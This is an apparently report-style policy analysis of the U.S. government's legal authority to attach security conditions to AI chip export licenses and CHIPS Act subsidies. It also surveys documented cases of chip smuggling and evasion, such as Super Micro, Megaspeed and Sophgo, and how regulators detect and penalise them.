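| The 25 percent duty on H200s bound for China | Contestable | It is an import duty that falls mostly on exports |
| Security terms for the funded plant in a new CHIPS award | Clearly allowed | The program's purposes include supply-chain security |
| Security terms for a recipient's other plants and customers | Contestable | The link to the funded project is weaker |
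| Government shares in return for a grant | Contestable | A federal court is considering it |
| A new term in a signed award without the firm's consent | Needs a statute | The award binds both sides |
| A security requirement for the chip tax credit | Needs a statute | Congress sets the terms of the credit |

### The power to set license conditions

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*). Under the act, the Commerce Department must require export licenses where appropriate. Its power expressly includes "imposing conditions or restrictions on United States persons and foreign persons" in connection with a license. BIS can therefore set duties for a Malaysian data center as well as for Nvidia, although it may struggle to punish the data center.

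Several other powers in the same list could be used for chip security. The department must require measures for compliance, collect the information it needs and monitor shipments. To help with enforcement, it must also require controlled items to be identified, as far as feasible. That wording would also fit a register of chip identities, though Congress probably had labels and paperwork in mind.

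The certifications that put American customers first have a weaker legal basis. The U.S. Code requires BIS to refuse a license for an export that would significantly harm the defense industrial base, but a cloud company waiting for Blackwell chips is not a defense supplier in the ordinary sense. To justify putting such customers first, BIS has to rely on the act's broader aim of maintaining American leadership in technology.

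### Few ways to sue

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the rule takes effect. A company can also ask a court to overturn an arbitrary agency decision. The U.S. Code exempts nearly everything the Commerce Department does under the export control act from both provisions. The main exception is that a firm facing a civil penalty gets a formal hearing.

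A company can still argue that BIS has violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers. The second argument rarely works. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court reserved it for cases in which an agency exceeds its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that the act did not allow BIS to put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labor, and a federal appeals court found that the company was unlikely to win.

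This makes even doubtful license conditions hard to overturn. It also prevents outsiders from forcing BIS to be stricter. If a campaign group believed BIS had approved more H200s than the 50 percent cap allowed, it would have no ordinary way to challenge the approvals in court.

### Could BIS require a new function in every chip?

A location check would mostly use functions that Nvidia's chips already have, so it is close to an ordinary license condition. Requiring tamper sensors in every advanced chip that BIS licenses would go much further, because it would influence how Nvidia designs its products. The act does not mention chip design, so BIS would probably rely on the last power in the list, which lets the department take "any other action as is necessary to carry out" the act, unless another law prohibits it. BIS already cited that power among its authorities for the January 2026 rule.

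The Supreme Court has made broad clauses like this less useful to agencies. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it held that an emergency power to regulate imports did not include a power to impose tariffs. A chipmaker could similarly argue that a power to license exports does not include a power to design products.

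BIS would have good answers. *Loper Bright* rested on the review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, which do not apply here. The export control act explicitly lets BIS attach conditions, so BIS would not depend on the catch-all alone. Justice Brett Kavanaugh also noted in 2025 that the Court had not usually applied the *West Virginia* rule to national security and foreign policy. However, three justices in the majority did rely on that rule in the tariff case, which concerned an emergency power over foreign trade.

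BIS could reduce the risk by reviewing license applications case by case for chips with the new function and presuming denial for the rest, rather than issuing a mandate. The January rule makes a similar distinction between exporters that supply its nine certifications and those that don't. Nobody has a right to an export license, so a court would find it hard to distinguish this approach from ordinary licensing. Nvidia could still sell chips without the function in the United States, because the act covers only exports and transfers abroad.

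The Chip Security Act, if Congress passes it, would remove most of the doubt about whether the government can require functions that detect diversion. If Congress drops it, opponents of a similar BIS rule would point out that lawmakers had considered the idea and declined to adopt it.

### License fees and export taxes

BIS has much less freedom to ask for money. The U.S. Code provides that "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. A court could enforce a prohibition this specific despite the limits on judicial review.

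The Constitution also forbids any "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from a state, and Congress cannot change that with an ordinary law. The Supreme Court has applied the ban strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it held that the government couldn't collect a federal tax on premiums for insuring goods in export transit, even though the tax also applied to many policies unrelated to exports.

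The government used to charge exporters 0.125 percent of the value of their cargo for harbor maintenance and called this a user fee. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998), the Supreme Court held that it was a tax, because the value of a cargo is a poor measure of how much the exporter uses the harbor. A real fee must roughly match the cost of the service.

A charge of 25 percent of a chip's value is too large to count as a fee for inspecting it, since no laboratory inspection costs thousands of dollars per chip. The remaining question is whether the charge falls on an export. In August 2025, the administration asked Nvidia for 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in connection with the licenses. That plan could be challenged as both a license fee and an export tax. The later arrangement collects the 25 percent charge as an import duty when H200s arrive from Taiwan for testing.

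The administration argues that the Constitution allows taxes on imports and that Section 232, the law behind the duty, permits charges as well as quotas. The Supreme Court accepted such charges in a 1976 case about oil. The government can also argue that the duty isn't a license fee, because customs collects it whether or not BIS later approves a license.

This defense has two weaknesses. First, the White House exempted chips imported for American data centers and several other domestic uses, so the duty falls mainly on chips that will soon be exported. In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), by contrast, the Court upheld a tax on cheese made for export because it applied equally to cheese sold at home. Second, under customs law the government normally refunds 99 percent of a duty when an importer re-exports goods unused. If Nvidia could claim that refund, the duty would raise almost nothing from sales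 to China.

The constitutional objection seems stronger than the objection about license fees. However, the Court does not seem to have decided whether the ban on export taxes protects foreign goods that enter the country only to leave again. It may not get the chance soon, because Nvidia, which pays the duty and would be the natural plaintiff, has more to lose by angering the department that approves its licenses than it has to gain by suing.

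These limits also affect how Washington could fund chip security. If BIS billed exporters for a network of landmark servers, it would violate the ban on license fees even if it charged only what the network cost. But BIS could require exporters to pay a private company for location checks, as they already have to pay a laboratory for testing. A discount on the 25 percent duty would be a less reliable way to fund security, because it would disappear if a court struck down the duty.

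### When export controls withdrew two AI models

The Commerce Department has used its export powers on AI models as well as chips. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls to force Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced ones until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

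The export law can have this effect partly because it covers transfers to foreign persons inside the United States as well as abroad. It also lets the department notify an individual company that it needs a license. An AI company with customers worldwide can't easily separate foreign users from American ones on short notice, so withdrawing the model may be the only safe way to comply.

The department can't use the act to restrict items that the main emergency powers law protects, including publications and other informational materials. This limit may matter more for models than for chips. It is an open question whether a trained model counts as informational material and whether publishing one is speech that the First Amendment protects. In the 1990s, academics who challenged the encryption export rules won some rulings that computer code is speech. A company that wanted to publish model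 weights trained on licensed chips could make a similar argument against BIS's restrictions on sharing them.

The withdrawal shows what the department can do in practice, but it is little evidence of whether a court would approve. The dispute seems to have ended without a ruling. A chip designer that received a similar order would face the same choice between complying at once and suing under rules that favor the government.

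### What Commerce can add to a subsidy

The CHIPS Act lists some terms that every award must contain, including the guardrails, and lets the secretary decide the amount and type of funding. Another section lets the department enter into grants, contracts and other transactions on terms that the secretary considers appropriate. Officials have used this broad wording to add conditions on childcare for workers and profit sharing, although the law mentioned neither and required only commitments to invest in workers and communities.

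A security term would be more closely tied to the law. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) lists supply-chain security among the national security criteria for the manufacturing awards. The notice for materials and equipment projects also includes cybersecurity and operational security. Commerce could therefore favor a packaging plant that records chip identities, or make those records a condition of the plant's award, and stay within the program's purpose.

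The Constitution limits conditions that interfere with rights such as free speech. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups fighting HIV and AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive federal money. The Court held that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use the money to control what a group says outside the funded program. An award that barred a chipmaker from criticizing export controls would raise this problem, but one that required a location check or a customer register probably would not.

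Lower courts have also rejected grant conditions that had little to do with the grant. In September 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that the Department of Homeland Security could not require states to help with immigration enforcement in order to receive emergency management money. States have special constitutional protection, so the case is only a rough guide for companies. But it suggests that Commerce would have an easier time defending security duties at a funded factory than duties that covered the recipient's other customers worldwide.

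A company that lost its grant over a new condition might also have trouble getting a court to restore it quickly. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that claims over canceled grants generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money, often years later, but it generally can't order an agency to restore a grant.

### Changing a signed award

The department can't simply add a duty to a signed award, but it can ask the recipient to accept one. GAO found that Commerce had amended awards for 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026, more than half of those with awards. Nine companies changed their workforce duties, for instance by dropping requirements to provide childcare. One company postponed the deadlines for two projects by two years so that it could add a third that would start production sooner.

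Most of these changes relaxed the terms or suited the company, but they show that renegotiation is common. That makes it more plausible that Commerce could add a security term to an existing award. By April, Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, about 42 percent of its direct funding, leaving roughly $18 billion to pay. A recipient might agree to keep chip records in return for a later deadline.

Commerce has also found grounds to cancel agreements. In September 2025, the Justice Department (2025) concluded in a legal opinion that Commerce had acted unlawfully when it created Natcast, a private corporation meant to run a national chip research center, because the CHIPS Act gave it no authority to do so. GAO reported that Commerce had canceled research awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress had provided. A company that accepted a costly security duty in return for future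 payments would have to consider that a later administration might stop paying.

### How Intel's grant became government shares

Intel's case shows how much officials can demand before they pay out a subsidy. In November 2024, Commerce agreed to give Intel up to $7.865 billion for projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. The company planned to invest more than $100 billion. Intel also agreed to avoid most stock buybacks for five years, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

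*Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), an Intel shareholder's lawsuit, quotes the company's chief financial officer calling the grant agreement "ironclad" in December 2024. By March 2025, the new administration had put the remaining payments on hold. At the end of June, Intel had received $2.2 billion and was waiting for another $850 million it had requested.

On August 7, 2025, President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan met Trump at the White House four days later. Trump later said he had suggested at the meeting that the United States should have 10 percent of Intel.

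Drawing on court documents reported by WIRED, Stan (2026) writes in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* that a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation." He accepted that the board could refuse but said he couldn't predict the consequences. The board's minutes described the proposed terms as unattractive, and the directors approved the deal two days later.

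Under the August 22 agreement, Intel gave the government 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, in exchange for $8.9 billion in unpaid awards ($5.7 billion from the grant and $3.2 billion for the Secure Enclave). The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on almost everything.

Commerce gave up its milestones, and each project now counts as complete once Intel has spent the full amount of the award on eligible costs, according to GAO. That amount is less than 8 percent of the investment Intel had announced. The agreement ended Intel's obligations only as far as the law allowed. The guardrails survived because Congress had written them, and Commerce could waive only its own terms. Warren concluded that Intel could resume buybacks as long as it didn't use CHIPS money for them.

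The deal did add one useful condition. If Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business within five years, a warrant lets the government buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. At the late November 2026 price of $57.40, those shares would be worth about $9 billion more than the government would pay for them. Existing shareholders would bear that cost, so the board has a strong reason to keep the foundry. Commerce wouldn't have to prove a breach or recover any money to collect, and the penalty grows with the company's value. A warrant tied to a security duty could work the same way if both sides could easily tell whether the company had broken the duty.

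### The lawsuit over the shares

Richard Paisner sued Intel's directors and the Commerce Department in March 2026. He argues that no law lets the department take stock in a public company. He wants the court to cancel the shares. According to Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026), the case moved from a Delaware state court to a federal court in April. The government and Intel both asked the judge to dismiss it in May. The court will hear the case on December 10, 2026.

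Paisner also argues that Intel got nothing meaningful in return, because the government only paid what it already owed. This argument is most convincing for the Secure Enclave money, which still depends on Intel doing the work it had already promised. It is less convincing for the $5.7 billion grant, because Intel had asked for only $850 million of it, about 15 percent, by the end of June. Intel received the rest before reaching the milestones and no longer had to reach them.

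The main question for future conditions is whether Commerce had the authority to ask for shares. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). The department is probably referring to the section on "other transactions". But law professor James Fallows Tierney argues in *Intel and the New State Capitalism* (2025) that Congress authorized grants rather than equity swaps, whereas it clearly approved government investment in the 2008 bank rescue.

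Tierney also notes that Congress did not adopt an amendment from Senators Bernie Sanders and Warren that would have required companies to give the government equity or similar rights. This is weak evidence that the law forbids such stakes, because lawmakers can refuse to require something and still leave officials free to negotiate it. Peter Harrell, whom Tierney quotes, thinks the government has "colorable" (at least plausible) legal authority to take stakes in companies.

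The Justice Department's opinion on Natcast makes its position more awkward. Eleven days after the Intel deal, the department treated the CHIPS Act's lack of explicit authority as a serious problem for the previous administration. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, since the Natcast opinion relied on a separate law about government-created corporations. But a judge may wonder why the same act should be read narrowly in one case and broadly in the other.

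Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment. When it announced the deal, Intel warned investors that a court or a later government might find the transaction unauthorized or void. If a judge canceled the shares, the government would lose a stake that was worth close to $25 billion in late November, and the parties would have to settle whether Intel must return the $8.9 billion and whether its old duties would revive.

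The judge could also dismiss the case without deciding what the CHIPS Act allows, for example because Paisner should first have asked the board to act. Commerce could then continue taking equity. The department has already begun to consider equity when it sets the size of new awards. GAO reports that USA Rare Earth gave it shares worth $277 million in exchange for a grant of the same amount.

Taylor-Kale (2026), in *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, counts about 30 government deals in companies and welcomes the lawsuit because Congress has not pushed back. Some senators have begun to push back. Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies*, reported in June that a Senate panel wanted to limit the Pentagon's direct investments and have a board oversee them.

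A ruling against the government would not threaten every added condition. A duty to record chip identities would serve the supply-chain security that Congress asked for, but it is harder to argue that taking shares in companies serves the act's purposes. A ruling for the government would probably make both conditions easier to defend.

### Chips made abroad

TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so American conditions must also cover chips that may never enter the United States. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* extends export controls to "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States." The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) interprets this to include many foreign-made chips produced with certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on such equipment, so BIS can attach conditions to a chip that goes directly from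 Taiwan to Malaysia.

In theory, the same rule covers many chips that Chinese foundries make with American machines, but a Chinese company that sells such a chip in China has no reason to apply for a license. Conditions on foreign-made chips work where the manufacturer needs American tools, its government cooperates and the seller wants to stay in the American market.

Foreign buyers also have fewer constitutional arguments than American exporters. In *AID v. AOSI* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A data center in Malaysia would therefore struggle to challenge a reporting duty on free-speech grounds, though the American company that sold it the chips could still assert its own rights.

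### Trade law and its security exception

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally allow governments to tax exports but not to restrict them through licenses, which is almost the opposite of what the American Constitution allows. For its export licenses, Washington relies on an exception for actions a government considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as an international emergency.

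The United States maintains that each government may decide when the WTO's national security exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, and held that panels can check whether an emergency exists. Another panel ruled against American steel and aluminum tariffs in 2022. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has not had enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so the ruling never took effect. China complained about the American chip controls in December 2022, but the complaint doesn't seem to have led to a ruling.

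Trade law is therefore unlikely to stop a security condition on an export license, but other governments could still cite it to justify retaliating. A condition that applied equally to buyers in every country would be easier to defend than one aimed at a few countries.

WTO rules also forbid subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods instead of imported ones. A CHIPS award could require secure chips without breaking this rule, but not if it required the security parts to be American-made. Government shares may also cause legal problems abroad. Intel warned investors that having the US government as a large shareholder could expose the company to foreign laws on subsidized companies.

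## How are conditions evaded, and who notices?

Smugglers usually evade a license condition by finding a buyer, a company or a country that it doesn't cover, sending the chips there with plausible paperwork, and later passing on the chips or their computing power. Each of the main methods defeats a different kind of condition, but one scheme often combines several methods.

| Method | What it gets around | Main example | How firm the facts are |
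|---|---|---|---|
| Resale through intermediaries | The license requirement for China | Super Micro servers sent through Southeast Asia | Prosecutors allege it |
| False end-user statements | The exporter's checks on its buyer | Hao Global of Texas | The company pleaded guilty |
| Purchases by a foreign subsidiary | Limits on Chinese companies | Megaspeed of Singapore | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
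| Remote access | Limits on possessing chips | Chinese developers renting chips in Southeast Asia | Well documented, and mostly lawful until November 2026 |
| A front customer at a foundry | The ban on making chips for Huawei | Sophgo's orders at TSMC | TSMC-made silicon was in Huawei's chips, but Sophgo denies supplying it |
| Shifting work to an affiliate | CHIPS Act guardrails | No public case | Hypothetical |
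| Taking money for existing plans | The purpose of a subsidy | Factories that firms announced before the act | Lawful, and hard to prove |

Hao Global is the clearest proved case of evasion. The company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 after exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. Courts have yet to rule on the larger cases.

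### Super Micro and the dummy servers

In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two other men with conspiring to divert servers to China. Agents had arrested two of the three when the charges were announced, and the third was a fugitive, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis report for Reuters that prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says it is cooperating.

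eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* describes the alleged route. A Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, ordered the servers. Super Micro shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm took them out of their packaging, put them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

Most headlines cited the $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have been more specific about part of that sum, alleging that about $510 million worth of servers, some with Nvidia's B200 and H200 chips, went to China in roughly three weeks in April and May 2025.

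Company-1 also had to satisfy auditors who came to see the servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants filled its warehouses with non-working replicas, and *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports similar preparations before a Commerce Department check in December 2025. If that is right, inspections can do harm as well as good, because inspectors who find the expected number of boxes give everyone a reason to stop looking.

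The January 2026 certifications would not have helped much, because they cover sales to China and these sales were nominally to Southeast Asia. They also rely on an exporter that wants to know who its buyer is, and one of the men accused here helped found the exporter. The license requirement that BIS added for several Southeast Asian countries in November 2026 would at least have put Company-1's orders in front of an official. An inspector could have exposed the replicas by requesting signed replies from the chips, which would have required only a list of the chips' identities and a way to switch the servers on.

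Prosecutors brought a second case the same month against three people who allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand (MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026)). Thailand is also on the November list, but smugglers can change countries faster than BIS can write rules, so a list of transit countries will probably always lag behind them.

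### Megaspeed

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official timeline. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, American agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead, but it has announced no charges.

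BIS did not blacklist Megaspeed until November 2026, 17 months after the visit. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the rule but did not claim that any had occurred. Suppliers now need a license to send Megaspeed and the six other companies any item covered by American export rules, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, so the listing mainly affects other suppliers.

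BIS could have acted earlier and more quietly. It can send a firm an "is informed" letter, which tells the firm that it needs a license to ship to a particular customer. An Nvidia spokesperson said the company never received one about Megaspeed (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Senator Tim Scott has asked Commerce for a list of all such letters since January 2025. Officials may have delayed because they didn't want to disturb a criminal investigation, but they haven't said so publicly.

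Jensen Huang told senators on December 3 that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect some servers still in their boxes. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), an AFP story, reported that he first became aware in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that he learned of the government's investigation in 2024. Both reports could be right, in which case Nvidia kept selling for months to a customer it knew was under investigation.

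Huang's admission was narrower than some headlines suggested. In his prepared statement to House members on December 1, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Representative Gregory Meeks said that by the end of that day's interview, Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Huang repeated the admission to senators two days later but did not say that Megaspeed had smuggled the chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The House committee's Republican majority said Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or what checks it had made.

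### Serial numbers in loan filings

Journalists found the best public evidence of restricted chips inside China. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that two Chinese firms pledged or described Blackwell equipment in a Shanghai data center when they borrowed money. The collateral one firm offered for a 96 million yuan loan included a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips that can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that such racks were too big to smuggle.

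*Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that The New York Times searched hundreds of pages of filings with China's central bank. The filings did not name Nvidia, but they listed the servers' serial numbers. The reporters looked up those numbers on the websites of Super Micro and Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, to identify the chips inside. They traced nearly 400 servers to three companies with ties to Alice Huang and her family. Most held H100s or H200s, and 28 held Blackwells. Many of the filings dated from before December 2025, when President Trump agreed to allow H200 sales to China.

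If each server held eight chips, the servers would contain about 3,200, roughly as many as DeepSeek reportedly used. The filings are good evidence because a borrower who invents a serial number risks committing bank fraud. But they don't show who brought the servers to China, and Super Micro says it did no business with the three companies. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026), an earlier investigation of procurement records, reported that universities on the American blacklist had also obtained Nvidia's chips.

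BIS could run the same searches cheaply, especially if licenses required server makers to report serial numbers when they shipped. But Beijing could prevent these searches by closing the filings to the public, and smugglers who learn of them will probably be more careful about what they pledge.

Location checks would have caught some of these servers if the chips were connected to a network and BIS expected them to respond. They would have missed the boxed servers that Megaspeed allegedly kept from Nvidia's staff. A contract that let inspectors open any box, and stopped shipments if they were refused, would have been more useful there. Nvidia's planned tracking software would do little about most of the servers the Times found, because it doesn't attest H100s or H200s.

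### Subsidiaries and rented chips

BIS's May 2026 guidance reminded exporters that a company with a Chinese parent needs a license wherever it operates, but an exporter often can't tell who controls a customer. Megaspeed's blacklist entry gives "7Road International" as an alias, and Megaspeed split off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. If a Chinese parent still controlled Megaspeed, Megaspeed's purchases needed licenses all along.

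Singapore's findings on Megaspeed suggest that a customer's own account may be unreliable. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. Singapore's home affairs ministry says it is still investigating Megaspeed and six people.

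American and Singaporean officials also seem to have cooperated less than they could have. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), Singapore asked for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance". A condition requiring buyers to prove their ownership would need such cooperation, because the company registers are in Singapore.

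A Chinese company that rents chips abroad doesn't have to hide its ownership from Nvidia. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips from a server maker partly owned by Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List, to an Indonesian telecom company. INF Tech, a Shanghai AI developer, rented them in a Jakarta data center. The chips were all at their documented location, and the arrangement was apparently legal. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Scott's complaint that Chinese developers use chips in the same way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

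Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, The Business Times reports. The November 2026 remote-access rule could have covered the Jakarta deal, but BIS would learn of a breach mainly from the data center's billing and login records, so it would depend on the operator to keep honest ones. Smugglers already buy through shell companies, and a developer could rent through one too.

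### A front customer at TSMC

The largest known leak involved Huawei's AI processors rather than Nvidia chips. In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die (the piece of silicon that does the computing) made by TSMC. American rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC informed the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching design. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

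BIS blacklisted Sophgo and related companies in January 2025, citing in its notice a risk that they would divert goods to Huawei rather than a finding that they had. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had them. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, put the number closer to three million.

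A 910B has very roughly a third of the H200's TPP, so two million dies would provide about as much computing power as 650,000 H200s. TSMC filled the orders believing they were for another customer, so nobody had to smuggle servers past customs.

No on-chip mechanism would have helped, because Huawei had designed the chip and had no reason to include one. The guardrails in TSMC's subsidy, which Commerce signed a few weeks after the discovery, don't cover manufacturing for a customer. BIS's 2025 rule for foundries fits the case much better, because Sophgo was not an approved designer and its orders would have needed a license. An official could then have asked why a company known for other kinds of chips wanted millions of large AI dies.

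TSMC had the best chance of noticing before a teardown firm did, because it had the design files and could have compared Sophgo's chip with Huawei's published specifications. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. A fine of that size would give other foundries a strong reason to make such comparisons routinely.

### Getting around the terms of a subsidy

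No CHIPS Act recipient seems to have been publicly caught breaking the guardrails, which may mean that firms comply or only that the awards are recent. The most likely gap is the 80 percent ownership test for a corporate group. A recipient that owned 75 percent of a Chinese venture might argue that the venture was outside the group and could expand freely. The recipient's own investment in the venture could still count as a banned transaction, so the scheme would work better if the venture borrowed the money itself.

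Taking money for plans already made breaks no rule. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020, Samsung announced its plant in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021, and Intel announced its Ohio project in January 2022, all before the CHIPS Act became law that August. But companies lobbying for a subsidy have a strong incentive to make plans that depend on it. Intel put off its groundbreaking ceremony in Ohio while Congress was debating the funding. TSMC's planned investment in Arizona grew from $12 billion in 2020 to more than $65 billion by the time of its award, and Commerce can't easily tell how much of that growth the subsidy caused.

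In a cruder case from China, Wuhan Hongxin, founded in 2017, promised a 128-billion-yuan chip factory and won backing from a local government. Its majority shareholder had paid none of the capital it had pledged, while the government's fund had paid its share. In 2020, the company used its most advanced lithography machine as collateral for a loan, and local officials admitted that the project was short of money. The project collapsed the following year without producing chips commercially. Tying payments to construction milestones, as most American awards do, would have limited the loss.

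### How many chips get through?

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so researchers have to estimate the number from incomplete evidence. In a June 2025 paper for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Their statistical model combined news reports, sellers' claims and assumptions about undetected trade. The range is more informative than the median, which could be off by a factor of ten.

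Two other figures allow a rough check. The Financial Times, drawing on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade, reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted processors had reached China in three months. At about $35,000 a chip, the price that Reuters' figures for H200 servers imply, $1 billion would buy nearly 29,000 chips, or about 115,000 a year at that rate. At the same price, the $510 million in the Super Micro case would buy nearly 15,000 chips, and Company-1's whole $2.5 billion about 70,000.

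These numbers are consistent with the CNAS median, but they aren't independent of each other. Some of the Super Micro servers may be among those the Financial Times counted. News reports can also count the same chips twice as they pass between dealers, and they miss trade that nobody has discovered. The allegation that a single network moved $510 million in three weeks suggests the Financial Times total was a low estimate. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) cites reports of at least eight networks that have each made transactions worth more than $100 million.

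The nearly 400 servers in the loan filings would amount to about 2 percent of the CNAS median for a single year. Public evidence on this scale can prove that smuggling happens, but it is little help in judging whether a new condition has reduced it.

### What BIS can see, and what it can punish

BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of $191 million in fiscal 2025. The servers that allegedly went to China in three weeks of 2025 were worth 2.7 times that budget. The administration asked Congress for about $303 million for the following year. BIS carries out more than a thousand end-use checks a year worldwide, on goods ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts. As of 2025, one export control officer, based in Singapore, was responsible for Southeast Asia.

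According to the joint statement, the Commerce Department noticed Megaspeed through its own monitoring. That may be right, but the department published the claim while it was being criticized for acting too slowly. In the Huawei case, a private laboratory made the discovery. Reporters found the servers in the loan filings, and Nvidia's staff encountered the boxes they couldn't open. BIS would probably learn more if license terms required companies to report promptly when customers refuse inspections, because those customers are unlikely to report it themselves.

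Penalties have grown, although comparisons are difficult. The joint statement reports that the administration has charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations. It also reports that monetary penalties in export control cases have risen eighteen-fold over the Biden administration's, but gives no totals. BIS fined Seagate $300 million in 2023, under Biden, for selling hard drives to Huawei. Eighteen times that fine alone would be $5.4 billion, so the claim probably rests on a narrower measure, such as the average penalty per case.

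How well a fine deters violations depends on its size relative to the profit and on the chance of getting caught. Seagate's fine was about 27 percent of the $1.1 billion in sales at issue. In February 2026, the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the machines it had sent through its Korean subsidiary to SMIC, China's largest foundry. If a seller makes a 20 percent profit on a forbidden sale, a fine at Seagate's rate would leave the seller ahead on average unless the chance of being fined was above about 73 percent. At the rate Applied Materials paid, a 10 percent chance would be enough to make the sale a bad bet, and raising the fine costs much less than catching seven times as many smugglers.

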